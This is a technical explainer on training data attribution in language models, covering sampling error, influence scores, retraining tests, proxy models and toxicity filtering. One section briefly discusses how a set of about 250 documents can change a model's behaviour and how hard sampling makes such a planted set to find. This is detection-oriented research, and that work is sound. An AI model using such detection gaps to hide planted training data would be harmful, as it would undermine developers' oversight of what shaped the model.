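The table shows that the sample contained some answers that ranked low, including 38 documents with factual answers for the 7B model. But it does not show how many of the failed questions had an answer in the sample. If the 35B model's top 500 lacked an answer for 28 of 40 factual questions, sampling could account for any number of those 28 failures, from none to all.

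The proportions also seem to combine the random search with the earlier, complete search of the top 500, since that search had already found exactly 15 documents with factual answers for the 35B model. If so, the researchers looked at all of the highest-ranking documents but only some of the rest, which inflates the share that rank highly. The comparison between facts and reasoning steps is more reliable, because the same bias affects both.

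The check is more useful for arithmetic. For 13 of the 20 questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500. These answers were in the sampled training data but had little measured influence, which counts against the idea that the model was retrieving them.

### What a sample can catch

Suppose k documents in the full training set are relevant to a query, and a sample includes each document with probability p. The chance that it contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

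| Relevant documents (k) | 1% sample | 0.25% sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% |
| 250 | 92% | 47% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 92% |

Often the aim is to measure how much a whole category of documents contributed, such as programming pages or astronomy reference works. With a sample, researchers can add up the scores of the documents they have and divide by p. This gives the right total on average, but the spread depends on how the influence is distributed. If sᵢ is the score of document i, then:

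standard deviation of the estimated total = √( (1 − p)/p · Σ sᵢ² )

Because the scores are squared, a few large ones add much more to the error than many small ones with the same sum. Here are three categories with a total influence of 100, each estimated from a 1% sample:

| Category | Documents expected in the sample | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 documents with a score of 0.01 | 100 | 10 |
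| 250 documents with a score of 0.4 | 2.5 | 63 |
| 1 document with a score of 100 | 0.01 | 995 |

The first estimate is accurate to about 10%. The last is useless: 99 times out of 100 it is zero, and otherwise it is 10,000. Samples therefore measure diffuse causes well and concentrated causes badly. (The single score of 100 is only for illustration, as it is far beyond anything that Grosse and colleagues observed.)

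The error is also hard to detect from the sample. When the sample misses the one important document, every score in it is zero, and so is any margin of error calculated from those scores. The problem is milder when the scores follow a power law like the ones Grosse and colleagues fitted. The few largest scores dominate the sum of squares, and the sample probably doesn't include them, so researchers will tend to think their estimates are more precise than they are.

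This fits another result from Ruis and colleagues. After adjusting for the amount of information in each answer, they found that documents at a given rank usually influenced factual answers more than reasoning, and that this influence varied much more across factual questions than across reasoning questions. They suggest that luck plays a larger part in whether a sample contains a highly influential document for a factual question. Failing to find the source of a fact in a sample is therefore weak evidence, but the finding that slope questions share influential documents should hold up well in a different sample.

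### Could the reasoning depend on rare documents?

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their results could instead mean that each reasoning answer depends on a few rare documents that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely because the documents that ranked highly were relevant, the correlations within each task were strong, and the control questions did not show the same pattern.

These points show that shared, procedural documents matter, but they don't show how much influence documents outside the sample have. If ten documents in the training set contained the worked solution to a particular slope question, a 0.25% sample would miss all of them 97.5% of the time. The sample would then still be full of general material on slopes, much as it is now.

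The number of possible questions provides a better argument, and a strong one, against the models recalling whole solutions. With two-digit coordinates, as in most of the published examples, there are about 66 million different slope questions, and the models could solve at least 80% of those they tried. It is unlikely that any training set contains worked solutions to most of them. But there are only 8,100 ways to subtract one two-digit number from another, and a corpus of trillions of tokens might contain nearly all of them. The case against recalling single steps therefore rests mainly on the partial search described above.

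### A cause of 250 documents

In a 2025 study, about 250 documents were enough to change the behaviour of models of several sizes. A rare but important cause of a model's behaviour could therefore realistically be a set of about 250 documents.

A 1% sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of the 250 documents. On average, it would include only two or three, among what could be tens of millions of others, and there is a 54% chance that it would include two or fewer. Researchers would notice these documents only if the scores placed them near the top, and the experience with C4 suggests that the scores often fail to do this even when the right documents are in the sample. If researchers did notice them, their estimate of the group's total influence would still have a standard deviation of 63% of the true value.

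The odds are worse for samples small enough for researchers to process. For a training set of one trillion tokens, 5 million documents are a 0.25% sample, which has a 47% chance of including any of the 250 documents. For ten trillion tokens, the chance falls to about 6%. If the number of documents needed stays near 250 as training sets grow, a sample of fixed size becomes less likely to include any of them.

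The shortlist has an advantage here, because a word search of the full corpus could find all 250 documents with little compute, but only if they share distinctive wording with the query, such as an unusual phrase. Using both methods covers more than either alone, though both could miss a small group of documents that have no words in common with the query.

### Scoring documents in groups

Adding up scores assumes that a document's contribution doesn't depend on what else is in the training set. Ruis and colleagues point out that removing many documents at once can have effects that the scores leave out.

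Their test suggests that the rankings are still useful for choosing groups of examples to remove. They fine-tuned an earlier 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then removed the 2,000 with the highest EK-FAC scores and fine-tuned it again. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 random examples and 43% when the ranking used gradients without the curvature correction. However, the test used fine-tuning data and scored every example. A similar test on pretraining data would have taken far more compute.

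Redundancy is the most obvious way in which the simple sum can fail. If a fact appears in 250 near-identical pages, removing one of them might change almost nothing, while removing all of them might remove the fact. Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, score whole groups of documents to allow for this. Let uᵢ be the direction in which training on document i would move the parameters. In simplified form, their score for a group is:

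group score = (sum of the documents' relevance scores) − λ · ‖Σ uᵢ‖²

Here λ sets the size of a penalty for redundancy, and is not the damping constant from earlier. Suppose two documents each have a relevance of 1. If both push the parameters in the direction (1, 0), their sum is (2, 0), with a squared length of 4. If one pushes towards (1, 0) and the other towards (0, 1), the squared length is 2. With λ = 0.25, the first pair scores 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the second scores 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. A method that only adds up relevance would give both pairs 2.

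The penalty comes from a lower bound on how much a single training step improves performance on the target. Full gradients would be too large to store, so GRASP approximates them using the model's final layer. It also splits the penalty into several parts and sets their weights using separate development tasks.

Min and colleagues tested GRASP on a model with 50 million parameters and a pool of 10 billion tokens. They retrained the model on many subsets of the data and compared the retrained models' results on five benchmarks with each method's predictions. The average rank correlation (the linear datamodeling score) was 0.361 for GRASP, 0.174 for TracIn (which multiplies gradients directly), 0.118 for TRAK and 0.051 for BM25. GRASP took 0.27 days to prepare, compared with 2.2 days for TracIn and TRAK, and could then score 100,000 subsets in about five seconds.

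This is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.361 still leaves most of the differences between subsets unexplained, and the model is tiny by current standards. GRASP also measures the relevance of individual documents differently from the other methods, so the redundancy penalty may not explain the whole gain.

Researchers who score groups still need the documents themselves, and a sample is especially poor at revealing redundancy. Researchers can see that two documents are near-copies only if they have both. A 1% sample has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any particular document, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing any particular pair. If a page has ten copies in the training set, the chance that the sample includes two or more is about 0.4%, so a copy that does turn up will almost always look unique. Researchers with access to the full corpus could find the other copies by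 searching it for duplicate text, without computing any gradients.

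## Checking influential documents by removing a fact or a grammatical rule and retraining

TrackStar's top result for a question about Alemayehu Shumye was a page about a different Alemayehu, and nobody could tell whether the page had influenced the answer or the score was wrong. Retraining can help with such cases. Researchers choose something a model has learned, remove every training document that teaches it directly, and train a new model on the rest. If the new model doesn't learn it, the removed documents helped teach it to the original model, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top. In *Under the Influence*, researchers at the IT University of Copenhagen ran this test on small language models they trained from scratch.

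### The three-step test

1. Split the training corpus into sentences that have a chosen property and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on everything and another only on the sentences without the property. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Score the training sentences for each of those questions, and count how many of the top ten have the property. This share is the precision.

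The property was either a grammatical rule or a fact. For grammar, the researchers trained models on samples of 68 million, 130 million, 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The models use GPT-2's design, with about 125 million parameters for the three smaller samples and 356 million for the largest.

Each test question is a pair of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The models trained on 5.6 billion tokens did as follows:

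| Rule | Example (wrong version in brackets) | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, rule removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars (all cars) | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Words like "anymore", which need a negative or similar context | I'm not playing anymore (I'm playing anymore) | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself (herself) | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| "Which" next to its noun | Which girls ran? (Which ran girls?) | 58.7% | 44.5% |

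For three of the rules, removing the examples lowered accuracy to around chance or below. The rule about "there" is easy to learn, and the filter caught only 78% of its examples in a hand-checked sample.

The researchers compared three attribution methods with a baseline, BM25. GradSim takes the dot product of gradients scaled to length 1, without correcting for curvature. TrackStar adds the curvature correction described earlier. K-FAC is EK-FAC without its final step, and leaving out that step made little difference in a side test.

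### The contrast score

A training sentence can make "The boy hurt himself" more likely because it is about boys or injuries, and have nothing to do with reflexive pronouns. To isolate the rule, the researchers subtracted one influence score from another:

contrast score = influence on the correct sentence − influence on the incorrect sentence

Here is an example with invented scores:

| Training sentence | Influence on "The boy hurt himself" | Influence on "The boy hurt herself" | Contrast score |
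|---|---|---|---|
| The boy hurt his knee. | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| The king admired himself. | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The sentence about the knee has more influence on the correct version, but almost as much on the incorrect one. The sentence about the king has a higher contrast score because it favours "himself" over "herself".

With ordinary influence scores, the contrast would estimate how much a training sentence widens the gap in log-probability between the two versions. The sign of that gap determines whether the model passes. The researchers scaled every gradient to length 1, so their contrast scores no longer estimate this change and are useful only for ranking training sentences.

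In practice, an investigator usually has only the model's output, with no incorrect version to compare. The researchers therefore also ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version alone. The results were similar for "there", for "which" and for facts, but precision was much lower for reflexives and for words like "anymore". An investigator could write an incorrect version by hand, but would already need to know which part of the output to change.

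### How often the top sentences had the property

For the largest grammar model, the contrast score gave these precisions:

| Rule | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words like "anymore" | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which" next to its noun | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on every rule, but on average seven of its top ten sentences for reflexives contained no example of the rule. The figures for "anymore" come from only 33 questions.

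BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, scored about the same as K-FAC on "which", and scored lower than the best gradient method elsewhere. Its perfect score is little evidence that it can identify causes, because it found the reflexive sentences by much the same criterion the researchers had used to define them. They had used a word list, and once the shared words cancel out, BM25 searches only for "himself" and "herself".

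Many of the top sentences that lacked the property had part of it. For words like "anymore", some had a negative without such a word, or such a word without a negative. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help because "his" also has to match "boy". Among the examples K-FAC found that fully had the property, 96% of those for reflexives and 79% of those for words like "anymore" contained the same word as the question. The scores seem to reflect particular words at least as much as the general rule.

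Precision changed only modestly with the amount of training data, except for reflexives, where it was much higher for the smaller models. That exception is hard to interpret. With 68 million tokens, removing all the reflexives raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%. The model trained without reflexives got 276 questions wrong that the original model got right, but it also got 312 right that the original got wrong. Many of the 276 questions kept for the analysis may therefore reflect chance differences between two training runs. The researchers trained each model only once, with the data in a different order for each model, so they could not measure how large such differences usually are.

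### Facts that survived removal

For facts, the researchers used BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The model chooses from a list of 5 to 60 answers, and the researchers counted a fact as learned only if the model chose correctly under three different wordings. Only 601 of the facts had both names, such as Warsaw and Poland, together in at least ten sentences of the 5.6-billion-token corpus. The researchers therefore trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, where 3,221 facts met this condition.

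They then deleted every sentence that contained both names of a learned fact. They also deleted sentences with only one of the names, unless that name appeared in 30,000 or more sentences. Even so, most of the facts survived:

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Facts learned by the full model | 113 | 659 |
| Still correct after removal | 61 | 398 |
| Lost after removal | 52 | 261 |
| Newly correct after removal | 30 | 158 |

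Some surviving facts may have remained in the corpus under names that the filter missed, and the model may have guessed others from common answers or related facts. The newly correct answers arose partly because the removal eliminated some wrong alternatives. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the data, the model had one fewer city to confuse with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the newly correct answers also suggest that some of the losses were accidental. Removing a fact is clearly harder than removing a reflexive pronoun, and these results don't fit well with the idea that the model learns each fact from a few particular sentences.

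For the facts that did disappear, precision was at most 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, followed closely by K-FAC. Of K-FAC's top ten sentences on Wikipedia, 19% contained both names and 66% contained only one. About 22% were fragments with no main verb, such as the dateline "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling gradients to length 1 favours such fragments because a single name accounts for most of their gradient. A smaller share stated the same relation about something else, such as that another city is the capital of Germany.

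The precision figures are strict because a sentence with only one of the names never counted as a hit, even if the researchers had deleted it with the others. But the figures are low enough that someone reading the top ten sentences would usually find more about the people or places in the fact than about the fact itself.

### What the samples can show

The researchers scored about 5 million sentences for each test, out of 146 million in the largest Common Corpus set and 196 million in Wikipedia. They drew the two kinds of sample differently, which affects what we can conclude from the results.

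For grammar, the researchers kept the proportion of sentences with the property the same in the sample as in the full corpus. The sample contains 3.4% of the largest corpus, so its top ten sentences correspond to roughly the top 290 in the full corpus. The researchers also tried K-FAC with 500,000 sentences, whose top ten correspond to about the top 2,900, and precision changed by no more than 4 percentage points. This is good evidence that a small sample can reveal the kind of sentence that matters, at least for a rule with plenty of examples, but weaker evidence about the very top of the full ranking, which neither sample shows.

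Sampling also complicates the comparison between model sizes. At an average of 39 tokens per sentence, the 68-million-token corpus has fewer than 2 million sentences, so the researchers presumably scored all of it. The top ten for the model trained on that corpus would then be the true top ten, whereas the top ten for the largest model come from a sample and represent a much longer list. Some of the apparent effect of scale on reflexives could come from this difference.

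For facts, the researchers took one fixed sample of 5 million sentences and added all the sentences for the fact in question, because a proportional sample would often contain none of them. For a fact with ten sentences in the largest Common Corpus set, a proportional sample would have a 71% chance of missing all ten. But this approach makes the search easier, because it guarantees that the relevant sentences are present and removes most of the other sentences they compete with (28 out of every 29 for Common Corpus and 38 out of every 39 for Wikipedia).

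If the scores stayed the same, putting the missing sentences back could only push the relevant ones down the ranking, so the precisions of 35% and 26% would be upper limits for a search of the full corpus. An investigator who doesn't know the cause of an output also can't add the right documents in advance. The factual results show how well the methods rank relevant sentences already in the pool, but not how often a sample would contain them.

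### Removing the influential sentences themselves

The Copenhagen researchers retrained without the sentences that had the property, but they didn't test removing the other highly ranked sentences, which could be real influences or mistakes. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* provides that test for grammar.

Its researchers, at Yale, studied 15 grammatical rules with five models trained from different starting parameters. They used a version of the contrast that gives most weight to pairs the model gets wrong or only just gets right:

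loss = −log σ(log p(correct sentence) − log p(incorrect sentence))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A pair has a weight of about 0.05 if the correct sentence's log-probability is higher than the incorrect one's by 3, and about 0.95 if it is lower by 3.

The researchers used EK-FAC to score all 2.4 million training sentences for each rule. They set aside the sentences that a hand-written filter identified as direct examples of the rule, and called the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences "indirect evidence". They then deleted those 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained with the same starting parameters and the same order of data. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and separately the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest.

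For every rule and every model, deleting the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences. Averaged over the five models, the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points across rules, with a median of about 12. Deleting the indirect evidence also lowered accuracy more than deleting the sentences BM25 chose. Deleting the indirect evidence for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, but on other rules by a median of only 0.3.

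For the five rules with enough direct examples, deleting the indirect evidence also did more damage than deleting 60,000 direct examples. But the researchers chose the indirect examples for their high scores and the direct ones at random, and for one rule, 87% of the direct examples remained after the direct deletion. The result therefore doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more in general.

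Most of the indirect evidence seems to work through grammatical structure. For the 11 rules where the comparison was possible, it met parts of the filter's structural conditions a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences did. One test, for example, covers agreement between a reflexive and its subject when a relative clause separates them. Typical indirect evidence for it has the reflexive and the subject, but with a simpler phrase between them. Some of the "indirect" sentences were direct examples that the filter missed because it checked only for words on a list. One contained "those products", where the determiner agrees with the noun, but "products" was not on the list.

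Because the Yale researchers scored the whole corpus, they could also measure how the share of direct examples changes further down the ranking:

| Rule | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 60,000 | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 90.0% | 60.9% | 14.9% | 1.17% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | 66.2% | 54.3% | 15.1% | 2.82% |
| Passive verbs | 29.4% | 29.4% | 12.7% | 4.30% |
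| Reflexives across a relative clause | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The top ten sentences in a 1% sample come from roughly the top 1,000 in the full corpus. By these figures, about six of those ten would be direct examples for quantifiers after "there", compared with nine out of ten in the full corpus's top 100. A researcher with only the sample would conclude that the model relied more on indirect evidence than the full ranking suggests. For passive verbs, the sample would give the right impression.

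The researchers chose the influential sentences using one set of test pairs and measured accuracy on another, but the same templates generated both, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect the templates' wording rather than the rule. The drops also tended to be largest for rules that the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored only 31% before any deletion. This kind of check also takes a lot of computing. Scoring took 190 hours on L40S graphics processors, and training the 275 models took about 5,700 hours on faster H100s.

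### Planted facts, repetition and distractors

There is no equivalent of the Yale experiment for facts at pretraining scale. The closest is fine-tuning on invented facts, as in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. Its Controlled Attribution Benchmark has two tasks. One uses the made-up functions mentioned earlier, each of which always returns the same value. In the other, the model learns to sort objects into two queues by one property, such as whether a vehicle has stalled.

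If N documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among the top N results. With 50 facts, choosing at random would give a recall of 0.02, however large N is. As the number of differently worded documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, EK-FAC's recall on the function task fell from 0.70 to 0.45, a much smaller decline than TRAK's. On the sorting task, no gradient method's recall exceeded 0.32 at any number of documents per fact.

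Some of this decline might be accurate, because each of 50 redundant documents has little influence by the usual definition. But together they are the only source of the fact, so a list that omits most of them is a poor explanation. Attribution for common facts in a pretraining corpus is likely to have the same problem.

The researchers then added one distractor for each document that taught a fact. A distractor copies the test question's format and ends in the same answer, but concerns a different function. With distractors in the data, TRAK's recall fell to almost zero at every level of repetition, and EK-FAC's also fell.

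The benchmark treats every distractor as irrelevant, which is debatable. Training on sentences that begin "The output of" and end in a certain value could well make the model more likely to give that value when a question starts the same way. A high score for a distractor might then reflect a real influence on the output, even though the distractor contains no information about the function in question.

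However, many of the failures seem to have been errors in the scores, because the two repairs described earlier (dropping the factor of 1 − p and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens) had a large effect. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and distractors, the repairs together raised the recall of directly multiplied gradients from 0.01 to 1.00 without changing the model or the data.

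Retraining supports this. On an existing benchmark based on T-REx, the researchers removed the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. Removing the largest set of documents reduced accuracy by 8% with TRAK's original scores and by 40% with scores that left out the 1 − p factor. For EK-FAC, the two repairs together increased the loss of accuracy from 30% to 46%. *Under the Influence* used the standard loss, so the same flaw may explain some of its low precision on facts.

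### What a list of influential documents is worth

Suppose a researcher has the real model and all its training data, and wants to know why the model gives 3,475 kilometres as the diameter of the Moon. Going by the Wikipedia results, two or three of the top ten sentences would mention both the Moon and the figure. Most of the others would mention only one, and a couple might be fragments such as picture captions. The researcher could reasonably conclude that text about the Moon contributed to the answer. The list would not show that any one sentence taught the model the figure, or that the answer would change without those ten sentences. In the Copenhagen tests, most learned facts survived the removal of every sentence the filter could find.

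For grammar, the Yale results justify the stronger claim that the most influential sentences matter as a group, including those with no direct example of the rule. But the group contained 60,000 sentences, and the experiment doesn't show which of them were necessary.

Gradient methods often fail to identify the responsible document even with the real data, so using a substitute dataset may lose less information than expected. If the methods find the same kinds of text influential in the substitute, the results preserve most of what a list of influential documents can reliably show. A text search for the distinctive words in the planted documents, however, would find nothing in a dataset that left those documents out.

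## Small models trained on the same data in place of the large model

Researchers can also keep all the data and save computation by scoring the documents on a smaller proxy model in place of the target, the model they want to explain. An earlier result was discouraging because the scores that Ruis and colleagues computed for their two models had almost no correlation with each other, but they did not check either set of scores by retraining. Most tests of proxies do check the scores this way, using the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

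### The linear datamodeling score

The LDS measures how well a set of influence scores predicts what happens when a model trains on different parts of the data. For a single query, it works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, for example half of the documents each time.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output for the query, such as the log-probability of the correct answer.
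3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the documents in it. The sum is the prediction.
4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose six documents have these scores for the question about the Moon's diameter: A = 5, B = 3, C = 2, D = 1, E = 0 and F = −2. Here are five subsets of three documents, with invented results:

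| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Log-probability after retraining | Actual rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | 8 | 1 | −2.1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C, F | 5 | 3 | −1.8 | 1 | 4 |
| B, C, D | 6 | 2 | −2.6 | 3 | 1 |
| A, D, F | 4 | 4 | −3.0 | 4 | 0 |
| C, E, F | 0 | 5 | −3.9 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6. With n subsets and no ties, the formula for rank correlation gives:

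LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7

A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means they did no better than chance. Five subsets are too few, because useless predictions would often score 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. With 50 subsets, a typical chance score is about 0.14. Researchers then average over many queries, but this removes less noise than averaging independent scores would, because every query uses the same retrained models.

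Researchers test a proxy by taking the scores in step 3 from the proxy and the outputs in step 2 from retrained copies of the target. This requires training the target dozens of times, so direct tests exist only for targets far smaller than today's leading models.

### Changing the whole training set

Before testing attribution scores, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) asked in *Small-to-Large Generalization* whether small and large models respond alike to a change in training data. They trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on each of ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and several sets selected to improve performance on a particular test. They compared the models' losses on six test sets.

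Agreement was usually close. For a model with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute than the largest, the R² between small-model and large-model losses was:

| Test set | R² |
|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 |
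| SQuAD (questions about a given passage) | 0.65 |

A proxy with 40 million parameters, trained with 370 times less compute than the largest model, agreed poorly with it on SQuAD and TriviaQA but closely on the other four datasets. The proxy had only 19 times fewer parameters, but the gap in compute is much wider because the larger models also trained on proportionally more text. On TriviaQA, making the proxy slightly smaller turned close agreement into poor agreement, so it's hard to know in advance how small a proxy can safely be.

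A small model can serve as a proxy even if it does badly at the task. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, some small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses still tracked those of the largest model. A model's loss can improve slightly without changing which answer it picks.

However, each of these correlations was calculated from only ten datasets, which were very different from one another. Replacing Wikipedia with scientific papers changes a model far more than deleting one encyclopedia article does. The figures are also averages over whole test sets, whereas attribution often concerns a single output. Khaddaj and colleagues found that agreement stayed high on the great majority of individual HellaSwag questions but was weaker on individual SQuAD questions.

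### Influence scores from smaller networks

Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers, using ResNets of different widths. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, TRAK scores computed on the target had an LDS of about 0.21, and scores from proxies up to 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of at least 0.19. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, the LDS fell sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller than the target.

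Attribution scores computed with the small proxy models were almost as accurate as those computed with the large target model, but both predicted the behaviour of retrained models poorly. Khaddaj and colleagues blame the limits of current methods and the randomness of training, and they warn that better methods might lose more accuracy when the proxy and target differ in size.

Two models can also have a similar LDS without ranking the same documents highly. If two sets of predictions each have a correlation of 0.2 with the actual outcomes, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.92 to 1. The results for images are therefore compatible with the near-zero correlation that Ruis and colleagues found between language models. The individual examples in the image experiments did seem to agree, though. For a photograph of a great white shark, the most helpful and most harmful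 training images overlapped considerably across three sizes of network.

Changing a network's design as well as its size gave less encouraging results. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, used three targets: a ResNet-9 that told cats from dogs, a Music Transformer that generated piano music, and GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Each had about 5,000 training examples. The researchers retrained each target on 50 random subsets and used the results to test TRAK scores from various proxies. In the last column of the table, the proxy also learned to imitate the target's outputs:

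| Target and proxy | Proxy's size relative to target | LDS | LDS with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-9** | | | |
| Same architecture | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| Wider version | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| Narrower version | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Deeper version | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| Simple convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
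| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| **Music Transformer, 6 layers** | | | |
| Same architecture | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
| 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| **GPT-2** | | | |
| Same architecture | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| TinyStories-GPT2 | 0.03 | 0.104 | 0.100 |

TinyResNet kept about two-thirds of the LDS with 1.5% of the target's parameters. The simple convolutional network was nearly four times as large as TinyResNet but did much worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy's architecture matters more than its size.

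That fits most of the table, but two results are hard to explain. ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as ResNet-9, and the nine-layer Music Transformer differs from its target only in the number of layers, yet both did far worse than smaller proxies. The experiments don't show why, so knowing the family of a secret model would not guarantee a good proxy. A developer who knows the exact design and only makes it narrower is much more likely to get one.

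### Why similar outputs need not mean similar gradients

Anyone who can query a model can train a proxy to imitate it, a technique called knowledge distillation. Zhang and colleagues hoped that this would bring the proxy's influence scores closer to the target's. The outputs became closer, but the LDS barely changed. The biggest improvement was from 0.284 to 0.312, and the LDS fell slightly for several proxies.

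A model's outputs are its current predictions, while its gradients show how those predictions would change with further training. Two models can have the same outputs but different gradients. For example, if training leaves w at 1 and b at 0, the models y = wx and y = wx + b give identical outputs for every input, but only the second has a gradient for b.

Now train each model for one small step on a document with input x. Let the error be the correct value minus the model's prediction. For a query whose input is 1, the prediction changes in proportion to error × x in the first model and error × (x + 1) in the second, because the second model can also adjust b:

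| Document | Input x | Error | Effect in first model | Effect in second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Document A matters more in the first model and document B in the second. Correcting for curvature does not always help. For example, if the training inputs have an average of 0 and a mean square of 1, the correction leaves the documents' influence scores unchanged. Comparing the two models' outputs would not reveal the difference either. Networks with different architectures differ in many more ways than one extra parameter.

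### What the LDS leaves out

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues computed TRAK scores on GPT-2 before it had been trained on any of the fine-tuning data. The LDS was 0.182, compared with 0.161 for scores from the fine-tuned model. The difference is probably too small to matter, since the table above gives 0.169 for fine-tuned GPT-2. Scores from the two models also worked about equally well for choosing which 60% of the data to fine-tune on, and both beat a random choice.

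Even untrained networks with random parameters produced TRAK scores with an LDS above zero, and they also helped to find deliberately mislabelled images. The LDS must therefore partly reflect similarity between examples as a given architecture processes them, rather than anything a particular model has learned.

This is useful for choosing data with little compute, but awkward for explaining a particular model. The LDS compares predictions with the outputs of models newly trained on subsets of the data, so it doesn't use the outputs of the finished model that someone wants to explain. Zhang and colleagues point out that the LDS therefore evaluates scores for a training recipe (an architecture, a training procedure and a dataset) rather than for one trained model. Two runs of the same recipe might give different answers for the Moon's diameter because they saw the documents in a different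 order or started from different parameters. The LDS would treat both runs alike, even if only one gave a wrong answer that needed explaining.

Some methods, such as those that follow every step of a training run, are meant to explain exactly these differences. Zhang and colleagues call for a test suited to such methods. Liu and colleagues came closer to one with GPT-2 by leaving out one document and retraining with everything else fixed, but this requires a separate training run for every document.

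### Choosing toxic text for larger models

A proxy can also help researchers decide how to change the data. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to make language models less toxic. They worked with a billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and began with Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters. Deleting the highest-scoring documents worked poorly.

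The researchers got much better results by scoring individual tokens:

1. For each token, they subtracted its influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, so that words such as "the", which help with both, would mostly cancel out.
2. They took tokens with scores in the top 1%, starting with the documents where such tokens were most concentrated, and added one neighbouring token on each side. They stopped at 2% of the corpus.
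3. They trained a new model to predict all the other tokens as usual but to give these ones a low probability.

The training loss was:

loss = −Σ(other tokens) log p + λ · Σ(selected tokens) log p

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers used λ = 1. They measured toxicity by generating 25 continuations of each prompt and recording the highest score from an automatic classifier, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a Pythia model with a billion parameters, the penalty lowered the average of these scores from 0.585 to 0.118. Using the same classifier to remove toxic documents lowered it only to 0.375. But the penalty also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 18.7 to 22.2.

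Coalson and colleagues used each of four models, with 160 million to about a billion parameters, as a proxy to choose tokens for the others. Toxicity differed by at most 0.044 from the result when a model chose its own tokens, and the smallest proxy, Pythia-160M, often did about as well as the largest. Scoring the corpus with the largest model, Llama-3.2-1B, takes 145 hours on one H100 GPU. Using Pythia-160M and faster arithmetic reduced this to 7.5 hours.

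This is good evidence that a small model can choose text for changing a larger one. It is weaker evidence about why the larger model was toxic, because the penalty trains the model to avoid the selected text, which goes beyond undoing that text's influence. In a test on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, setting λ to 0, so that the model ignored the selected tokens, reduced toxicity from 0.57 to about 0.30. The full penalty reduced it to 0.14. The selected tokens therefore seem to have been a cause of the toxicity, but the comparison between proxies used the full penalty.

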